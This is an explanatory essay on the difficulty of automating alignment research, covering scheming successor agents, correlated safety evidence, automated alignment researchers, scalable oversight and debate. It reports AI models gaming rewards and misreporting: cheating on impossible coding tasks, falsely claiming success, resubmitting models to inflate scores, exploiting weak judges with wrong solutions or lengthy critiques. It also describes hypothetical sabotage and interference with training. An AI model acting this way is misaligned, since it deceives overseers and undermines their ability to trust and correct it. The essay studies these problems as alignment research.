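If taste is holding research back, the number of experiments should grow faster than the number of changes that make it into the final recipe. But a shortage of computing power could have the same effect, because even a company with excellent taste would have more ideas than it could test at full size if it had too few chips. To find out which is responsible, a company could randomly divide its research budget between directions chosen by models and by people. If both halves yielded similar gains for the same computing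 power, the models' taste would no longer be holding research back. A few dozen projects would be enough to detect a large difference, although each would take months.

If benchmarks and loss are a sufficient signal of improvement, gains on them should keep matching gains on things nobody optimised, such as how often users can rely on a model's work without redoing it. If the gap between the two grew, that would mean the process was mainly improving what it could measure.

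The next year of data should also make it clearer whether the speedup compounds. If AI already causes most of the acceleration at Anthropic and continues to improve, the company's pace should rise well above twice the old rate without faster growth in computing power. If the pace stays at about twice the old rate, either the boost happened only once or harder problems are using up the extra effort. Outsiders could track this only if developers kept publishing the scores and dates of their unreleased models, since the change in 2026 was not clear from public models alone.

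## Judging automated work on alignment

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend, even when nobody is checking. The results of capabilities work, which makes systems more able, eventually become clear in use. If the worked solutions don't improve the successor's mathematics, the developer will learn this from test scores or from losing customers. But if they make the successor more willing to deceive its developers, that might not show until deception would benefit it and nobody could stop it.

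Each of the three obstacles may therefore be more serious for alignment. The most important outcome could come too late to serve as feedback. Partial credit is riskier, because a method that removes nine of ten kinds of dangerous behaviour may be worth much less than nine tenths of one that removes all ten. A leading plan for aligning future systems is to have AI do much of the research, including the research used to decide whether its own successor is safe.

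### Feedback that is unsafe to collect

A member of the UK AI Security Institute's alignment team explained the problem with judging by outcomes in a note to colleagues, *Automating alignment may be harder than automating capabilities*. The most direct way to evaluate something is to try it and see what happens, but this can be dangerous. Giving a new drug to patients shows whether it works, but it may kill some of them. Testing it on cells in a dish is safe, but the cells may not respond as a patient would.

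The note compares three ways to train an AI to make money. A developer could reward it for the value of a virtual trading wallet, for the value of a real one, or for raising a company's valuation by any legal means. Each step brings the reward closer to what the developer wants and adds financial and legal risk. But the risk rises gradually, and even a reckless company that chose the last option could probably survive several attempts and learn from them. Similarly, in capabilities research, people may be unable to tell from a proposal whether an idea is good, but a good idea eventually improves a benchmark.

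Alignment may have no middle ground between a dangerous direct test and safe substitutes that could mislead. The direct test would be to release a superintelligence that might be misaligned, watch for a catastrophe and then correct the training. One safe substitute is to reward research that looks good to human evaluators, but this could produce research that only looks good.

This claim is narrower than the claim that capability research is safe to automate, which the note's author does not believe. Scarce results are about equally a problem for capability and alignment research, but the two differ in whether a developer can safely collect the result.

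How much this matters depends partly on how gradually AI improves. If each model is only slightly stronger than the last, a dangerous tendency should appear first in a model too weak to do great harm, giving the developer safe and fairly direct feedback. If abilities jump, the developer may learn little about the stronger model from tests on the weaker one. The author names this as one point of disagreement, along with how much today's experiments can teach us about systems more capable than people.

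### Tasks that people misjudge

In *Automated Alignment Is Harder Than You Think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) base their argument on a distinction between crisp and fuzzy tasks. A crisp task has clear criteria, and experts reliably agree on the answer, as with a mathematical proof. A fuzzy task lacks clear criteria, so reasonable experts may disagree, as the TASTE researchers did about safety proposals. Many fuzzy tasks are still easy to supervise. For example, people can tell whether a photograph shows a bus, even if they cannot write down the rule they use. On a hard-to-supervise fuzzy task, however, human judgement is systematically flawed, so asking more people does not help much.

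Scientists have often misjudged such questions. In the nineteenth century most physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium, the luminiferous aether. An experiment by Michelson and Morley in 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually changed their minds. Physicists could correct this mistake because it did no lasting damage in the meantime. Bowkis and colleagues doubt that alignment researchers can count on the same chance to correct theirs.

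In one hypothetical scenario, a developer builds a series of AI agents, each more capable than the last. Agent 0 and its human colleagues gather evidence about whether Agent 1 is scheming, meaning that it covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. They combine the evidence into an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that Agent 1 is not scheming. If the estimate is high enough, the developer deploys Agent 1, which then helps to assess Agent 2, and so on. The developer relies on experiments and judgement from each generation, whereas the Gödel machine would have needed a proof before it switched to a successor.

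Bowkis and colleagues worry that agents with no hidden objective could produce an assessment that is convincing but wrong. They set aside two other ways the plan could fail. An agent could sabotage the research, or nobody might find a way to align the next agent, though the developer would at least know about that second failure.

Some errors would be in individual results. Researchers cannot put a powerful AI in a position to do serious harm and watch what it does, so they study proxies, such as honesty tests or weaker models deliberately trained to misbehave. An agent could run such an experiment flawlessly and still misjudge what it implies about the next model. Other errors would come from combining results that are each correct.

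### Ten papers that share an assumption

Bowkis and colleagues give the example of ten papers by Agent N, each with evidence that Agent N+1 is not scheming. All ten might rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave, such as the theory that training selects one character from the many a model has learned to imitate. The following numbers are illustrative.

Suppose the developer initially thinks there is a 50% chance that Agent N+1 is scheming. Each paper reports that the agent passed a different test. An agent that is not scheming always passes. If the shared theory is right, a scheming agent passes each test half the time, independently of the others. But there is a 10% chance that the theory is wrong, in which case a scheming agent always passes too.

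For a single paper, a scheming agent would have passed with probability 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 = 0.55. If the developer treats the papers as independent, the probability that a scheming agent passes all ten is 0.55¹⁰, or about 0.0025, and the estimated chance of scheming falls to 0.25%. But the theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten. The true probability of ten passes is

0.9 × 0.5¹⁰ + 0.1 ≈ 0.101,

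and the chance of scheming is 0.101 / 1.101, or about 9.2%.

| Evidence | How the developer combines it | Chance of scheming |
|---|---|---|
| Ten papers | As if independent | 0.25% |
| Ten papers | Allowing for the shared theory | 9.2% |
| A hundred papers of the same kind | Allowing for the shared theory | 9.1% |
| Ten papers and one test that does not need the theory | Allowing for the shared theory | 4.8% |

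The careless estimate is too low by a factor of about 36, even though no paper contains a mistake and each could have stated the 10% doubt. Ninety more papers of the same kind would barely reduce the risk, while a single test that doesn't rely on the theory would almost halve it.

In this example the developer knows about the shared theory and how doubtful it is, but real research may share assumptions that nobody has noticed. A group of papers can also be dependent even when every pair of them is independent, and the pattern of dependence can change suddenly. If Agent N+1 learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had ruled this out would fail at once. Safety engineers draw diagrams called Bayesian belief networks to record which pieces of evidence depend on which. Bowkis and colleagues think such methods may help, though the diagrams can only include dependencies that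 someone knows about.

### Why AI errors may be harder to find

Human research has the same faults, so the argument depends on reasons to think AI research will be worse. The most persuasive reason is that AI agents are optimised through training. Suppose an agent makes 100 mistakes, reviewers catch 50, and training then removes the kinds of mistake they catch. The agent makes 50 mistakes next time and the reviewers find none, so the work has improved but wrongly appears perfect.

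Agents may also make mistakes that no person would think to look for. One might name a file scheming_test.py, which would reveal to the model under test that it is being tested. Copies of one agent share weights and training, and therefore blind spots, so their papers will probably share errors more often than papers from separate human groups do. Agents also write more than people can read carefully. The best argument that a superintelligence is safe might use concepts that people cannot understand.

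The damage could spread further once agents invent the measures as well as optimise them, because a flaw in a measure affects every study that relies on it. A developer might ask an agent to pick a few decisive papers for people to check. That would make the evidence easier to combine, but the developer would have to trust the agent's choice.

Bowkis and colleagues offer these as reasons to expect trouble, but they do not measure how often reviewers miss AI errors. They cite tests on impossible coding tasks in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely reported success 29% of the time. The testers caught those failures, so the figures show that models misbehave on such tasks but do not measure how much misbehaviour goes unnoticed.

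### Anthropic's automated researchers

Automation already works well on alignment failures that can be measured. *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026) describes agents built from Claude Opus 4.8 that tried to reduce ten failures in small open models. The failures included deception, flattery of the user's opinions, and giving in to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get round safety training.

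For each failure, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. An agent read the literature, proposed a training method, wrote a short paper about it before seeing any results, and trained the small model for about 30 minutes on one chip. A separate evaluator then measured what fraction of the gap to a perfect score the method had closed on each of three to five benchmarks. It combined these fractions using the geometric mean, which is zero if any fraction is zero, so a method had to improve the score on every benchmark. The evaluator also rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities. The agents never saw the test questions, and one further benchmark was hidden from them entirely.

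The agents' leading method improved scores on the hidden benchmark for all ten failures. The gains remained when the researchers applied their selected methods to models up to 4.7 times larger. The methods also did better in nearly all of the audits, in which another AI invents new scenarios to provoke bad behaviour. Results from optimising against only one benchmark did not generalise, which suggests that the selected methods generalised in large part because of the variety of measures.

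Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers spent up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the failures. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven. On deception, Anthropic says that the agents closed 85% of the gap and the people 20%. But the people could not test and revise their ideas, and the agents' result was partly luck because it was the best of roughly 150 scored methods. Chen, Wen and Kirchner do not treat this as a direct comparison. Agents did no better when they started from a human idea than when they chose their own direction, which is more telling than their lead over the researchers.

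The check on general abilities could detect only drops of more than about 11 to 13 points, and scores for following instructions fell in all ten cases, by 9.5 to 12 points in five of them. A monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a higher score by chance. None of the methods the researchers reported came from cheating.

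The closest test of the self-improvement plan reversed the usual roles by having Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for a slightly more capable model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the early version scored 65% on an audit of all ten failures, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. So a weaker model can do much of the work of aligning a stronger one, at least by this audit. But Sonnet 5 was optimising for the audit, so the score probably overstates the improvement.

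*Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, an earlier Anthropic project by Wen, Qiu and colleagues, shows that a measured gain can disappear. Agents looked for ways to train a strong model using only a weaker model's supervision. Their score, the "performance gap recovered", is 0 if the strong model does no better than its weak teacher and 1 if it reaches its full ability. According to Anthropic, two researchers reached 0.23 in seven days, and the agents then reached 0.97 in five more days for about $18,000. The Decoder reports that the results vanished in production.

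### Does progress have to wait for fuzzy tasks?

Jan Leike, who works on alignment at Anthropic, argues in *Alignment is not solved* that the problem remains open, although in his experience simple interventions work well on current models. For example, after Anthropic added some targeted training data, one kind of misbehaviour by agents fell to essentially zero, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Researchers can also measure progress in many areas, using the performance gap recovered, automated audits and automated attacks on safeguards. In other areas, they could write a rubric and refine it until it is hard to game.

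Anthropic devoted much of its 2025 research on scalable oversight to hard fuzzy tasks but made little progress, and Leike does not claim that these tasks are under control. He calls present work alignment "on easy mode", because people can still read and understand what models do. But he thinks people need only build a system that is as good as they are at alignment research and trustworthy enough to do it, and that this system could then work out how to align a superintelligence. Human experts should be able to follow its work, since it would be in their own field. If the system lacked research taste, it could make up for this by trying many ideas, filtering the results and repeatedly replicating the interesting ones.

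Replication would catch lucky results, but it would not help in the example of the ten papers, because the tests would come out the same way each time. In a related objection, a reader commenting on Leike's essay argued that human science corrects itself because different groups make different mistakes, and that a field staffed by copies of a few related models would lose this. The reader added that fuzzy judgement runs through the whole of the work, so nobody could check it as a separate step. An agent that writes a program for an experiment also decides what to plot and which patterns to mention, and reviewing every such choice is impractical. Leike answered that most of these choices matter little, and that people will keep checking the important results for some time.

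The disagreement is partly about which choices matter. A badly chosen plot in one study does little harm, but the same bad choice in every study could hide the same problem each time. Researchers could measure this by planting errors of judgement in a collection of AI-written papers and counting how many change the overall conclusion without a reviewer noticing. Bowkis and colleagues propose a similar exercise, in which one team hides errors and another looks for them.

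### Judging the work and judging how it came about

People often accept work they cannot check. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Carlsmith (2025) distinguishes evaluating an output from evaluating the process that produced it. An expert can assess a string theory textbook by reading its arguments, while anyone else can ask who wrote and reviewed it. Most judgements combine both kinds of evaluation. A detective believes a detailed and consistent alibi partly because few suspects could invent one, so the same alibi from a superintelligence would be very weak evidence.

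Evidence about an AI researcher's process could come from tools that reveal what the model is trying to do, or from studying how it generalises. For example, if people can grade physics problems at the first two levels of difficulty but not the third, they can train a model on the first level and test it on the second. Success on the second level is some evidence that the model will also do well on the third. A scheming model could spoil this evidence by behaving well only where people can check, so Carlsmith gives priority to detecting and preventing scheming.

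Carlsmith also divides research by how people evaluate it. Sometimes they check only whether a number went up. In what he calls normal science, they use experiments and mathematics to test each other's interpretations, and their record is good. In conceptual research, such as philosophy or forecasting the distant future, they have to rely mostly on thinking, and their record is much weaker. Much alignment research is normal science, and Carlsmith would automate that first, then use it to find better ways of evaluating the conceptual part. Some conceptual questions are especially hard to check. For example, if a model finds no gaps in a safety argument, people cannot easily confirm that there are none, though they can usually check whether a gap it points out is real.

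Carlsmith is somewhat reassured that companies also face evaluation problems in their capability research and have strong reasons to solve them. But a team that misses a flaw in a safety argument may not get to try again, as a capability team can after a failed training run.

### Training on what can be checked

One remedy is to train a model on tasks that people or programs can score reliably, and to rely on the skill carrying over to tasks they cannot score reliably. For example, to teach a model to design experiments that reveal dishonesty, a developer might train it to predict the results of existing honesty tests, hoping that good predictions require understanding what makes models dishonest.

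In *Where and What to Reward?*, Yin, Fu and colleagues (2026) tested how far skills carry over in small models. They trained copies of a 4-billion-parameter model on 5,000 prompts each, varying only the prompts and the source of the reward. The conversation scores are length-corrected win rates against another model's answers, as judged by a language model.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Open-ended conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
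|---|---|---|
| None | 71.6% | 4.3% |
| Mathematics problems, reward for correct answers | 79.8% | 29.9% |
| Conversation, reward from a model of human preferences | 79.2% | 61.2% |

Training on checkable mathematics improved conversation a good deal, but only about half as much as training on conversation did. More checkable data may not close the gap, since another model of the same size, trained on 46 times as many checkable questions from many fields, reached only 30.3% on conversation. Training on conversation improved mathematics almost as much as training on mathematics did.

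This favours training directly on open-ended tasks, but such training helps little where nobody can supply a reliable reward. The reward model in this experiment worked because people are good at recognising a helpful answer. Bowkis and colleagues make the same point about models' skill at writing. Writing is fuzzy but easy to supervise, so models may write well because they received good feedback. Their success is therefore weak evidence that skills spread to tasks where feedback is bad.

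They also point to a circular problem. The remedy is meant for tasks that nobody can evaluate, but checking whether a skill has carried over to a task requires evaluating performance on that task. A developer would need either a theory that predicts how training generalises or a better way of judging the task itself.

### Splitting the problem, and setting AIs against each other

Scalable oversight methods use AI to help people judge work they could not judge alone. The simplest is decomposition, in which an AI splits a hard question into easier ones, people answer those, and a rule combines the answers. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and colleagues proposed in 2018, one AI defends an answer and another finds and attacks its weakest step, so the judge has to examine only that step.

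The best evidence that debate helps in training comes from Google DeepMind's *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (Kenton, Janzer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers trained a model on mathematics problems, with a weaker model as judge. In the ordinary set-up, the model wrote a solution and its reward, *r*, was the share of the judge's eight verdicts that went in its favour. In the debate set-up, the same model also played a critic, whose reward was 1 − *r*. The researchers knew the correct answers but used them only to measure the results.

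With the weak judge alone, the model soon learned to write wrong solutions that the judge accepted. Its reward kept rising while its accuracy fell from a peak of 72.6%. With debate, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and stayed near that level for much longer. Training on the correct answers gave 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap between that and the judge-only peak. The stability matters more than the two extra points because, without known answers, a developer cannot tell when accuracy has peaked and training should stop.

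Debate worked only after the researchers limited the critic to 150 words. In early runs without a limit, the critic wrote longer and longer attacks and won on almost every problem, because the judge favoured length. Kenton and colleagues think critics will probably exploit the judge by default. In a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, the critic learned to win with spurious objections. A word limit also suits research poorly, because a real flaw may take more than 150 words to explain.

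Debate also needs a critic that knows more than the judge. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) tested five pairs of models on programming and logic puzzles. Debate helped in three pairs, where the critic was better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones and the judge checked what the critic said. In the other two pairs, the critic had no clear advantage, and judges checked less once they had a critic's opinion to summarise. Five pairs are too few to establish a rule, but the condition is discouraging for a self-improving system, because a critic that is a copy of the researcher may have no advantage on the errors that the researcher cannot see.

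*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) found that debate helped human judges. People chose between two statements about unfamiliar technologies, then read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 and chose again. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, whereas people who heard from only one AI adviser did not improve. Accuracy started low because the researchers had arranged for about half the people to begin with a false general belief, but 57.6% is still not far above the 50% expected from guessing. Among AI judges, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4 fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, although that fall could be chance.

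### Why correlated evidence is a problem for debate

The theory of debate has advanced further than the experiments. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) describes a protocol that lets a judge test a large claim by examining a few small ones. Suppose an AI called Alice defends a claim that people would believe if most of the 99 papers on the subject were correct and supported it. Alice says that 66 do. If the claim is false, at most 49 do, so at least 17 of Alice's 66 papers are incorrect or don't support the claim. If an opponent, Bob, picks one of the 66 at random, he has at least a one in four chance of finding one of those.

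Bob can then challenge that paper in the same way, and Alice has to defend it with smaller claims. After three such rounds, a person judges the single small claim that remains. If Bob has at least a one in four chance of succeeding in each round, one debate exposes a false claim with a probability of at least 1/64, and about 290 debates expose it with a probability of 99%. Checking everything would mean judging 99³ (about 970,000) small claims.

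The method fails if Alice says that exactly 50 of the 99 papers support the claim, because one bad paper would then overturn the majority and Bob would have to check all 50. Li and colleagues therefore let Bob win by showing that an argument is too sensitive to single errors. They also prove that no protocol can do fundamentally better if it treats human judgement as a black box that answers questions.

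The protocol assumes that every small claim has a right answer that the human judge will give, and that both sides have agreed in advance how to combine the answers. A safety assessment may meet neither condition. Some of the small questions are still fuzzy, such as how much an experiment on a weaker model reveals about a stronger one. Bowkis and colleagues think splitting the problem is still useful as long as each part is easier to judge than the whole.

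Problems with combining the answers are harder to fix. Suppose Alice defends the safety of Agent N+1 with the ten papers that share a theory. Bob would find no mistake in any of them, because each is correct given its assumptions. The argument also passes the sensitivity test, since nine papers would remain if one failed. Yet all ten fail if the theory is wrong, and a majority vote treats them as ten independent pieces of evidence. Bob could object that the papers depend on each other, but the judge would then have to decide how strongly, and people are bad at answering that kind of question.

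Bowkis and colleagues suggest avoiding part of the problem by condensing the evidence. An agent would periodically replace a large body of research with a few new studies designed to capture what had been learned. A second agent would try to predict the original conclusions from those studies alone, and its accuracy would be the score. People would have fewer papers to check and fewer dependencies to track, but a theory that all the original research took for granted would carry over into the new studies.

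Researchers can test such methods now on questions that experts find easy and other people find hard. Experts supply the right answers, and researchers check whether non-experts reach them with AI help. To test how a method handles correlated evidence, researchers would have to include questions in which many findings depend on one doubtful assumption, so that merely counting findings gives the wrong answer.
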